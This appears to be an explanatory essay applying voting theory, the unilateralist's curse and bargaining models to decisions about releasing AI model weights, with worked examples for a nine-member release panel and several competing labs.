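*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) studies a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to take an irreversible step. If voters choose to remain in the European Union, they can still vote to leave later, but they can't reverse a vote to leave. Similarly, a developer that offers hosted access to a model can still release the weights later, but can't undo that release.

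In each period, staying gives every voter half a point. Leaving gives 1 point to voters who benefit in that period and nothing to the rest. The share of voters who benefit changes from one period to the next, so a large majority today says little about who will benefit later. If leaving were reversible, the group would do best by following the majority each time. Since it is not, the group should leave only if the share of beneficiaries reaches

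p* = 1/2 + the option value of staying,

where the option value is what the group gains by being able to decide again next period.

If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the cutoff has a simple form. Write d for the discount factor, the weight that voters give to a point next period compared with a point now. The option value is then d × p*²/2, which is the discounted average benefit of being able to stay whenever the share falls short of the cutoff. Setting p* = 1/2 + d × p*²/2 and solving gives

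p* = (1 − √(1 − d)) ÷ d.

The more a group cares about the future, the more agreement it should need before it gives up later choices. The cutoff is 59% when d is 0.5, 76% when it is 0.9 and 91% when it is 0.99. On a panel of nine, these round up to six, seven and nine votes.

Sometimes no majority is large enough to justify leaving. If on average only 40% of voters benefit from leaving, and d is above 0.83, the group should never leave, even in a period when nearly everyone would gain. Simple majority rule can also lead to very bad outcomes in this situation.

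Suppose 100 hospitals jointly own a model and vote each year on whether to publish its weights. Hosted access is worth 5 points a year to each hospital. Publication is worth 10 points to each hospital that benefits that year and nothing to the others. In half of all years 60 hospitals benefit, and in the other half only 20 do, so publication is worth an average of 4 points a year per hospital. The discount factor is 0.9.

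Keeping the model hosted forever is worth 50 points to every hospital. Publishing now is worth 46 to each of the 60 hospitals that would benefit this year, so all 100 would rather never publish. But suppose one of the 60 expects the others to vote according to this year's gains. Publication will then pass soon however that hospital votes now, and waiting another year is worth only about 43 points to it, so it votes to publish. The other 59 do the same for the same reason. Each vote is sensible given the others, so game theorists would call this an equilibrium, although every hospital would like to avoid it.

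There is also a good equilibrium, in which each hospital votes to keep the model hosted because it expects the others to do the same. Both equilibria are possible under simple majority rule, and which one occurs depends on what the hospitals expect of each other. A two-thirds threshold rules out the bad equilibrium here, because support for release based on one year's gains never exceeds 60%.

Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can be much more harmful than setting it too high. If the group should never take the irreversible step, a low threshold can lead it to do so almost immediately, and the loss grows without limit as voters care more about the future. If the step is usually beneficial, too high a threshold only delays it. Voters also reduce this delay, because those who would lose today start to vote for the step once they see that another chance could be years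 away. The loss then stays below the value of one period in which everybody benefits.

That asymmetry supports setting the required level of agreement too high rather than too low for open weights, but the argument assumes that the delayed option keeps its value. In the model, leaving is as good in ten years as it is today. A language model will be out of date long before then, and a rival may publish an equivalent within months.

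### Repeating close votes

Shortly before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, leader of the UK Independence Party, said a 52–48 vote to remain would be "unfinished business", but a two-thirds vote would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turned this into a formal rule. Under it, a group needs a set supermajority either to adopt the irreversible option or to rule it out for good. If neither side reaches the required share, the reversible option stays in place and the group votes again.

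Suppose the hospitals adopt this rule and require 60 votes for either final outcome. In a year when only 20 hospitals benefit, the other 80 can now reject publication permanently. A hospital that would benefit this year therefore no longer has to assume that publication will eventually happen. If it waits, there is an even chance that next year's vote permanently chooses hosted access, and waiting is worth 46.4 points compared with 46 for publishing now. It votes to wait, which removes the bad equilibrium without raising the threshold for publication above 60%.

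When the irreversible step is sometimes worth taking, the threshold matters as much as before, and the best threshold is still p*. The two-sided rule's advantage is that a mistake in setting the threshold does less damage when the step should never be taken, provided voters care enough about the future.

The release panel could require seven votes to publish the weights and seven to rule out publication. If neither side got seven, the panel would allow hosted access and vote again after six months. A decision to rule out publication would have to last, because the rule loses the effect that made it useful if members expect the question to return anyway. But a later board could overturn the decision, and somebody could steal the weights. A permanent refusal can also be a mistake, particularly if it rests on the abilities of a model that everyone will consider weak in three years. A refusal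 that lasts only for the life of that model would be easier to defend.

### The case for a simple majority

A supermajority rule lets a minority keep the status quo against the wishes of most members. This is the objection behind May's theorem, under which only simple majority rule treats all members equally and favors no option. Moldovanu and Rosar accept that the harm can be serious when change is likely to help and the status quo could last a very long time.

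Simple majority is also the best rule when the two options are symmetrical. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove this for a group with a common goal. If both answers are equally likely to be right, both mistakes are equally harmful, and each member is equally good at recognizing either answer when it is right, no other rule that counts all votes alike does better. Messner and Polborn find a similar result in their model when members' interests hardly change over time. The software firm's owner knows that he would benefit from open weights both this year and next. He would learn nothing new about his interests by waiting another six months, so option value is no reason to require more than a simple majority.

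If a difference between the options, such as permanence, is the reason for requiring extra votes, it also determines which option should need them. The step that is harder to undo should need more votes, even if it preserves the status quo. If most of the panel wants to close hosted access and could reopen it next week, requiring six votes to close it might spare users some disruption, but a later vote could restore everything else.

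### When unanimity makes mistakes more likely

Requiring all nine votes may not be the safest rule, even if a bad release is much worse than a wrongly blocked one. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why, using criminal juries. Conviction corresponds to release, and an innocent defendant to an unsafe model. The jurors all want the right verdict, they vote without discussing the case first, and they acquit unless every juror votes to convict.

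When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can therefore reason that, if her vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt and she is probably mistaken. She may then vote to convict. If the other jurors reason the same way, their votes no longer reflect what they saw, and unanimity is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

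The effect on the panel can be calculated from the earlier figures. Suppose publishing an unsafe model loses 200 points and blocking a safe one loses 75. If each panel member is right 70% of the time and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, the formula gives six votes as the best threshold.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of publishing an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
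|---|---|---|
| Six votes, members follow their own judgement | 2.5% | 27% |
| Nine votes, members follow their own judgement | 0.002% | 96% |
| Nine votes, members vote strategically | 3.5% | 72% |

In the strategic case, a member who thinks the model is unsafe votes to publish it about 56% of the time. At that rate, such a member is indifferent between the two votes, so nobody can do better by voting differently. Unanimity makes both mistakes more common than the six-vote rule does. On a panel of 101, the chance of publishing an unsafe model under unanimity rises to about 4%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that this chance never falls to zero, however large the panel becomes.

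Unanimity does not always have this effect. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that when all members are equally accurate and the threshold is set correctly for the losses from each kind of error, no member can improve the group's decisions by voting against their own judgement. At any other threshold, at least one member can. With nine members at 70% accuracy, unanimity is the right threshold when the loss ratio is between about 377 and 2,050. A member with doubts should then vote no even if the other eight have seen signs of safety, because eight favourable judgements and one unfavourable one are not enough evidence to justify release. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring unanimity for moderate risks than for extreme ones.

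Real juries also differ from the model. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict (Povilonis, 2026). If the jurors disagree, the jury "hangs" and there is no verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds hung juries to the model and, separately, lets jurors exchange limited information. In each version, under certain conditions, jurors have no reason to vote against their own judgement, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

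The experimental evidence is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a decision like a jury's. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, much as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. People seem to vote strategically, but not consistently enough to produce the paradox in groups this small.

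### What carries over to a panel of nine

The panel talks before it votes, so it resembles Coughlan's jury more than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's. A member with doubts can explain them and ask what the others have seen, rather than guess it from the fact that her vote might be decisive. How much this helps depends on whether people speak up. Feddersen, quoted in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), thought that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

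This conflicts with the earlier advice about shared mistakes. Separate written opinions protect independence, but if they are also the final votes, the panel votes without discussion, like the silent jury. The panel can avoid both problems by collecting non-binding assessments, discussing them, and then voting. The final votes will be less independent than the assessments, so the assessments are the better measure of how much evidence the panel has.

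The assumption that panel members share a goal is less realistic. The error-cost formula treats every vote as a sincere estimate of safety, but a product manager whose bonus depends on a release this quarter is not voting that way. Letting such members vote only on commercial matters, and not on safety, would bring the panel closer to the formula's assumptions than any change of threshold.

Messner and Polborn, like Moldovanu and Rosar, assume the opposite, that votes reflect changing interests. This assumption suits a group of hospitals or countries better than safety reviewers. A panel shouldn't copy their percentages into its rules, because those figures depend on a particular spread of gains and losses. The Brexit model also assumes an electorate so large that one person hardly counts, whereas a single vote on a panel of nine is worth about 11 percentage points.

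The error-cost formula is the best starting point for the panel. If members are right about 70% of the time and a bad release is 10 to 100 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked one, publishing weights should need six to eight of the nine votes. Requiring all nine makes sense only if a bad release is at least several hundred times as harmful. If it is thousands of times as harmful, even a unanimous vote by members this accurate is not enough, and the panel needs better tests before it votes on publication.

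### Finding an option that everyone accepts

The threshold matters less if the panel can find an option that all nine members can accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* proposed mixing a powerful model with a more robust one, and it studies how to search for such an option when reviewers answer only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". In its example, three reviewers score three options from 0 to 1, and each requires a minimum average score.

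| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for option A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score for option B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Score for option C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum average score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to all three reviewers. A mixture of 25% A, 60% B and 15% C scores 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32 with them, so all three accept it. A vote limited to A, B and C could not have selected this mixture.

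The search method starts with a candidate mixture, which each reviewer accepts or rejects. When a reviewer rejects it, the method varies the proportions to find that reviewer's exact limit, then tries a new mixture within every limit found so far. It ends with either a mixture that everyone accepts or proof that none exists. For example, if two reviewers each insist that a different option handle at least 60% of the traffic, no mixture can satisfy both. The panel then knows that it needs a new option, such as a version with stronger safeguards, rather than more discussion of the old ones.

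The method is practical for nine members and three options, but the number of questions grows with the size of the group and the precision required. It also relies on truthful answers, and a reviewer who wants a stricter outcome could overstate her minimum.

It is also of little use for open weights, since nobody controls the traffic to a published model. The panel could instead draw lots and publish with a probability of 15%, which a reviewer who cares only about averages might accept. But if the draw favoured publication, she would face the full risk she had objected to. The search for an option that everyone accepts is most likely to succeed among the reversible ones, and if it does, the panel can postpone the vote on publication without leaving the model unused.

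## When one party can release alone or block alone

The panel's threshold for publishing weights applies to only one developer, however high it is set. Suppose five companies have each trained a similar model, and any of them can publish its weights without asking the others. Once one company publishes, everyone has access to the model's abilities, so the most optimistic company in effect decides for all five. If publication required the consent of all five, the most pessimistic company could block it.

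### One optimist is enough

When any one member can act for a whole group, the group tends to act too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the "unilateralist's curse" and show, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, that it arises even if every member wants what is best for everyone and nobody's judgement is biased.

In their model, a release has a true value, positive or negative, that nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the actor releases if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 (the release would do harm) and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

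1. An actor releases by mistake if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time.
2. Each actor therefore holds back 84% of the time, and all five hold back about 42% of the time.
3. At least one of the five releases in the other 58% of cases.
4. If the five voted and respected the result, three of them would have to make the same mistake at once. That happens 3% of the time.

When any one actor can release an AI system alone, the chance that somebody does reaches about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. Auctions have a similar problem, called the "winner's curse". Even if bidders are accurate on average, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

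In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but only Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did. He expected them to do "little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is milder when others can undo the action, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it doesn't disappear. Reversal takes effort, harm may occur before anyone notices it, and people who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

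### Vetoes cause the opposite mistake

Now suppose the release would do good, with a true value of +1, and any of the five actors can veto it. Each wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time, so at least one of them vetoes it 58% of the time. A majority would approve it 97% of the time.

| Rule for the five actors | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 58% | 0.01% |
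| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |

Requiring consensus, with no release as the fallback, therefore reduces harmful releases but blocks more beneficial ones. If harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, vetoes do less damage than a majority vote only when a harmful release is at least 18 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. If the five must all agree to *withdraw* a model, a harmful model has a 58% chance of staying in use.

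Bostrom and colleagues compare such vetoes to those in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what is good for the world. The United States, for example, said it vetoed a 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements because it would impede peace talks.

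### Three ways to correct the bias

To remove both biases, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to release or block something alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this, which differ in how much the actors need to know about each other.

Actors can share their data and reasoning in the hope of reaching the same estimate. To do this, they must know who the others are and be able to talk to them, and they may have to reveal something dangerous. For example, a company that describes exactly how its model breaks into a network has already disclosed part of what it was deciding whether to release. Even after full discussion, the actors may still disagree.

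Actors who can't communicate can instead reason like the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model and ask what it would mean if their choice were decisive. A company's decision to release matters only if all the others hold back. Their restraint is a sign that the model may be harmful, so the company should require a higher estimate of its value before releasing it. If true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best cutoff is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a cutoff of 1, the chance that any of four actors releases the harmful model falls from 50% to 9%, but the chance that none releases a beneficial model with a value of +1 rises from almost nothing to 6%.

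To choose the right cutoff, each company needs a fair idea of how many others could release, how accurate they are, whether their errors are independent, and whether they're making the same adjustment.

The third way is to defer to the group when acting, whatever one privately believes. An actor can follow an existing law or custom, or call a majority vote among those able to act and respect the result. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, because one person's errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Five companies that had never spoken to each other could similarly let the one with the largest computing budget decide, if they all knew which it was, but nothing would correct that company's mistakes.

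Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that when a real vote is impossible, an actor should imagine one and release only if it expects a majority to approve. But an actor that knows nothing about the others' opinions will expect them to have seen roughly what it saw. If it thinks release would be beneficial, it will therefore predict a majority in favour and release, as it would have done without imagining a vote. The imagined vote helps only if the actor has reason to think it is unusually optimistic, such as knowing that three rivals have had similar models for months and haven't released them.

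### What careful reasoning can achieve alone

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often leave out a condition of the original result, that the actors simply follow their own estimates. Suppose each of five companies is right 70% of the time and the release is as likely to be good as bad. If one company favours release and the other four oppose it, the release has only about a 7% chance of being good. A company that realises this will not release just because its own estimate is favourable.

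But if all five stay silent for this reason, a company can learn nothing from the others' silence about what they saw, so it should release after all if its own estimate is favourable. Since neither always releasing nor always staying silent is stable, the stable strategy is to act partly at random, as the panel's strategic voters do. With these figures, each company with a favourable estimate releases about 42% of the time.

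| How the five companies decide | A bad release goes ahead | A good release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 83% | 0.2% |
| Each allows for being decisive | 49% | 18% |
| One chosen company decides | 30% | 30% |
| The majority decides | 16% | 16% |

With careful reasoning, the chance of a bad release stays near 47% however many companies there are, instead of approaching certainty. But if both kinds of mistake matter equally, the five companies would do slightly better by leaving the decision to one of them, no matter which, and much better by voting.

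### How people behave when one decision is enough

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make this adjustment in *It Only Takes One*. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose the risky event shared the same goal but had different information about whether the event would further it.

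The participants often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they imposed events too often. The fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

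Baldava's computer simulation in *Unilateralist* reconstructs one of the games. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a reward. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case everyone gets whatever is in B. Each member receives a private hint that is between 51% and 100% likely to be right, and chooses B only if the hint favours B strongly enough.

Baldava approximated the participants' choices with a formula. In a group of three with one cent at stake, people chose B once they were about 76% confident, close to the best level of 75%. In a group of thirty they should have waited until they were about 95% confident, but by the formula their cutoff was 76.5%. Raising the stake to a dollar added about four percentage points, which made groups of three slightly too cautious and left groups of thirty far too bold. The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern because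 they come from a simplified copy of the experiment.

In older bidding experiments, people failed to lower or raise their offers enough. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the results, which Holt and Sherman published in 1994. Buyers made offers for something whose value only the seller knew, so they could have learned about its value by considering when a seller would accept. When this reasoning called for lower offers, buyers offered 3.78 on average instead of the ideal 3.00. When it called for higher offers, they offered 0.74 instead of 1.00. When it called for no change, they offered 2.03, close to the ideal 2.00.

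Companies may act more rationally than individuals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms' bidding in federal auctions was impressively rational. But firms that bid regularly can learn from overpaying, while a laboratory publishes few models that could cause a disaster and may learn little from the releases that went well.

### When existing institutions are enough

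In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, even if rivals would not, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Market economies also depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most fail, but society benefits from their attempts.

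Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, for activities that governments regulate poorly, and for new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would combine all three, though AI at the time did not. He also thinks large technology companies need to be more careful than small ones, because they can give a product to huge numbers of people before regulators react, and a popular product is hard to ban.

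The drug comparison works reasonably well for a staged release. A company can rely partly on later checks to catch its mistakes if it gives a thousand testers hosted access, but not if it publishes the weights.

### The historical case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule against acting alone would only slow progress, because conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from doing so. Its examples of people whom many now admire for ignoring the opinion around them are Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The post adds that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger,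 and that opponents should argue about specific harms.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, saying it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had always followed their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this "embarrassing".

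They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than the ones who did damage. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may have been lucky. Science and invention may have been a single long gamble that happened to turn out well, even if each generation took too much risk.

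These explanations have different consequences. If people were lucky, they should follow the principle from now on. If the curse offset too much deference, and people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists are less deferential than they once were, because prizes reward originality, but they do not measure this.

The famous examples also differ from publishing a model. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who did not share their goals, whereas the curse concerns people who do. A commenter on the post says the same of Galileo and Ellsberg. Petrov prevented something from happening, and hospital staff could have stopped washing their hands if it hadn't worked. A closer parallel is what happened at the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it in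 the late 1970s. They thought the public value of ending the secrecy outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Nobody could take the information back, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were right.

Another commenter recommends thinking alone but acting together, much as the panel would if it collected separate assessments before a binding vote.

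### Several laboratories with similar models

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists five conditions for the curse: actors share goals, each can act alone, the action matters for those goals, their judgements are fallible, and they decide independently. AI companies that could publish open weights clearly meet the second, third and fourth conditions, but they only partly share goals and only partly decide independently.

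Companies share some goals, such as avoiding a disaster, but they also compete for customers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which some researchers said that any developer would lose too much by withholding a model's abilities while competitors deployed theirs. Their opinions don't establish what companies will do, but competition would make a harmful release more likely. If each of the five companies expected a private benefit of 0.5 on the scale of the first example, it would release whenever its estimate was above −0.5. The chance that at least one released the harmful model would then rise from 58% to 84%.

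Companies' judgements may not be independent either. If all five relied on one published test, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% instead of 58%, but a vote would no longer reduce it.

A default rule inside one company does little to change what other companies do. In an earlier example, a panel that needed six of nine votes would publish an unsafe model about 2.5% of the time. If five companies each had such a panel, and the panels judged independently, the chance that at least one published would be about 12%. If one company instead relied on a single manager who was right 70% of the time, the chance would be about 37%. Even if the other four never published anything, the chance would fall only to 30%. Once some companies are careful, improving the least careful one reduces the risk far more than making the others stricter.

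National rules can bind the companies in one country, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this may only move the unilateralist's curse to the level of governments. The country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it.

### What a shared default would need

For a shared default to work, companies need a way to know which others have comparable models. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could release enormous energy, and he vowed to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

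An AI company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models could make the same mistake and release its own because it wrongly thinks a competitor is about to release one. Companies will be reluctant to show each other these models, but they could report test results in confidence to an outside body, which would tell them only whether the default now applied.

The companies also need a common trigger. Suppose they agree to withhold the weights of any model that scores above a danger limit. If each company runs its own test, and each test has a 16% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one company thinks it is free to publish is again 58%. If the outside body applied the median of the five results to everyone, the chance would be 3%.

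Each company then needs a reason to keep its promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those that need several parties' consent, and unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. A company can promise unconditionally to withhold its weights, but it alone bears the burden of withholding if a rival publishes. Promising to withhold only as long as the others do removes that risk. However, one publication, or even a false rumour of one, could free every company from its promise.

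An agreement between companies can have both of the problems in this section. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) notes that forming an agreement always requires every party's signature, while almost all agreements between sovereign parties, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, let any party withdraw. A single sceptic can therefore keep a shared default from starting, and a single optimist can leave it and publish. Requiring everyone's consent to leave would prevent such withdrawals, but only if a court or another outside power could hold an unwilling member to the agreement. A deposit that a company lost by publishing early might serve the same purpose. A notice period would also help if the company could not publish until it ended.

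It must also be clear who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the climate. Four agree to respect a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth, since it would influence the others without giving anything up. They also see a case for including people who could not act themselves. Otherwise, the hospitals that might suffer the break-ins would have no vote, and neither would companies that stopped building dangerous models because they thought the risk too high. Leaving out those companies would tilt the result towards release.

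A shared default has worked at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause gave them a clear fallback, and the conference gave it an end. AI companies with investors to satisfy would probably find a similar pause harder to keep.

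An agreement among the most powerful companies can also be harmful. The 2013 draft gives the example of a criminal cartel that any one of its bosses can destroy by leaving. Society may be better off if those bosses find it hard to cooperate. Large AI developers could likewise use a joint rule on withholding weights to protect their paid services from free competitors. This abuse would be harder if outsiders had a vote and the shared default expired unless the members renewed it.

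## How the fallback changes bargaining and delay

A default can change what members agree on and how long they take, even if it never comes into force, because a member who likes it does not need to persuade anyone. On the panel's first Friday, three of the nine members wanted to hold the model back. If the default is internal use, those three can get their way by prolonging the discussion until noon. If it is hosted access for a thousand testers, they must win votes for something stricter, while the four who favoured hosted access can wait.

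### What each side gets without a deal

Economists call the result of failed talks the "disagreement point". The mathematician John Nash made it part of a theory of bargaining in 1950. If an agreement gives two parties u₁ and u₂ points, and failing to agree gives them d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

If the parties can pay each other, each ends up with its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

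Suppose the developer and the forty hospitals are negotiating next year's price for the service, which is worth 100 points to them together, and they split any gain from a deal equally. If no contract means no service, and neither side has an alternative, they get 50 points each. Suppose instead that last year's contract continues until they sign a new one, and is worth 60 points to the developer and 20 to the hospitals. A new contract adds 20 points, so the developer gets 70 and the hospitals get 30. If the service stops but the hospitals can return to an old record system worth 30 points, the hospitals get 65 and the developer gets 35. The developer's share halves between the last two cases, although the service is the same.

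Each side can also improve its own disagreement point. Hospitals that keep the old record system working get a better price even if they never switch back to it. Nash's formula assumes that the parties always reach a deal, so it helps explain the terms of agreements but not the delays in reaching them.

### The power to propose

On many committees, one member writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal studied such votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their main case, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and proposes a figure to the voters. If the voters reject it, the law determines what the schools can spend.

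The same reasoning applies to access to an AI model. Suppose access is measured on a scale from 0 (internal use only) to 10 (hosted access for anybody, with every function switched on). The product managers write the proposal and want 10. The member with the deciding vote wants 5 and dislikes options equally if they are the same distance above or below it, so she accepts any proposal at least as close to 5 as the fallback is.

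| Fallback | What the managers propose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Nothing | 5 |
| 7 | Nothing | 7 |
| 10 | Nothing | 10 |

The voter wants an access level of 5. If the fallback is 0, a proposal of 10 is no further from what she wants, so the managers can get full access. If the fallback is 4, she would reject anything above 6. If the fallback is above 5, she would never vote for more access, so the managers make no proposal and the fallback takes effect. In this example, a fallback of no access and a fallback of full access both lead to full access. Romer and Rosenthal describe a similar result as "seemingly perverse and paradoxical", because most voters can be better off when the official may raise some taxes without asking them.

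A higher voting threshold weakens the proposer. If the nine members want 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, the member at 5 has the deciding vote under simple majority. If a proposal needs six votes, the member at 4 has the deciding vote, and the managers can get only 8 when the fallback is 0.

The managers also have less power if the deciding member fears too much access more than too little. If each step above 5 is twice as bad for her as each step below, a fallback of 0 lets the managers get at most 7.5. Many members probably have this fear about open weights, so a strict fallback is less risky for open weights than the table implies. The safety researchers have the same power when they write the proposals. If they want 0 and the fallback is 10, the member at 5 will accept a complete withdrawal.

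Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their theory in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The limit was roughly a figure based on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% for every year since. The 1916 figures varied widely, so districts had very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to their current spending.

Before 1987, Oregon's fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district spend at least as much as it had the year before if voters rejected the new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the theory in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good evidence for a moderate fallback because it comes from real votes before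 and after a rule change. However, school budgets are easy to adjust by small amounts, and the effect may be weaker when members choose among only three or four forms of release.

### Why members reject good proposals

The discussion so far assumes that the deciding member knows exactly what she is voting on. But the developer often knows much more about a release plan than the panel does, and has chosen that plan from several. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how this can leave a group with the fallback even when both sides would prefer the proposal.

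Suppose the developer has several workable plans and shows the panel one. A plan gives the developer x points and the panel 2 − x, while the fallback gives both of them nothing. The values of x are random (Ali and colleagues use an exponential distribution) and average 1, so about 86% of plans are good for both sides. If the panel can't judge plans at all, the developer shows the one with the highest x. With K plans to choose from, that highest value is on average

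1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

When the developer has three plans, it is 1.83, so the panel gains slightly by accepting. With a fourth plan, it rises to 2.08, so the panel expects to lose and should refuse.

Now suppose there are eight plans, and the panel has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the plan it sees. The developer has a reason to be moderate, because an informed panel would reject a selfish plan. In equilibrium, 84% of the developer's proposals are good for both sides, but the panel accepts only 34% of all proposals. It has to reject most of the plans it cannot judge, because accepting them all would tempt the developer to offer worse ones.

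Both sides lose from this. The developer gets 0.58 points on average and the panel 0.10. If the developer could commit to proposing only plans that benefit both, they would get 1.47 and 0.53. Both would do better even if the developer let a computer pick one of the eight plans at random.

Both sides can gain when the panel is more likely to be able to judge a plan, mainly because more good plans pass. Ali and colleagues find that showing the panel a broad menu of plans can also help, although a short menu may make acceptance less likely. These results come from a model, and Ali and colleagues use the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles to illustrate it, not to test it. In the model, the developer has a selfish reason to pay for independent testing, because the panel's ignorance keeps the developer's own good proposals from passing.

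### When today's agreement is tomorrow's fallback

A panel that runs a hosted service has to make decisions repeatedly, and whatever it agrees on this month stays in place if it can't agree next month. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that this kind of fallback makes parties disagree more often than they would if the fallback never changed.

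Suppose the hospital service has two settings, full and restricted, and the product managers and safety researchers must both consent to any change. The table shows how many points each side gains per month from full rather than restricted service.

| Kind of month | How often | Managers' gain | Researchers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 in 4 | +6 | +2 |
| Ordinary | 1 in 2 | +4 | −4 |
| After a security alarm | 1 in 4 | −5 | −6 |

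In half of all months the two sides want the same thing, which is full service when all is quiet and restricted service after an alarm. If they care about later months as much as the present one, they still never change the setting:

1. Suppose the service is restricted and the month is quiet. The researchers would gain 2 points this month from full service. But it would then continue through any ordinary months before the next quiet month or alarm. On average there is one such month, which would lose them 4 points, so they refuse.
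2. Suppose instead that the service is full and there is an alarm. The managers would gain 5 points this month by restricting it. If they could count on restoring full service in the next quiet month, they would expect to lose only 4 points in the meantime and would agree. But they know the researchers would refuse to restore it, so they refuse too.
3. The researchers now know that full service would continue even after an alarm, which gives them another reason never to accept it.

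The current setting matters only in months when the two sides disagree. Each side therefore votes for the setting it would want in those months, even when it would prefer the other one today. This makes disagreement more common, so the current setting matters more, and both sides defend it harder.

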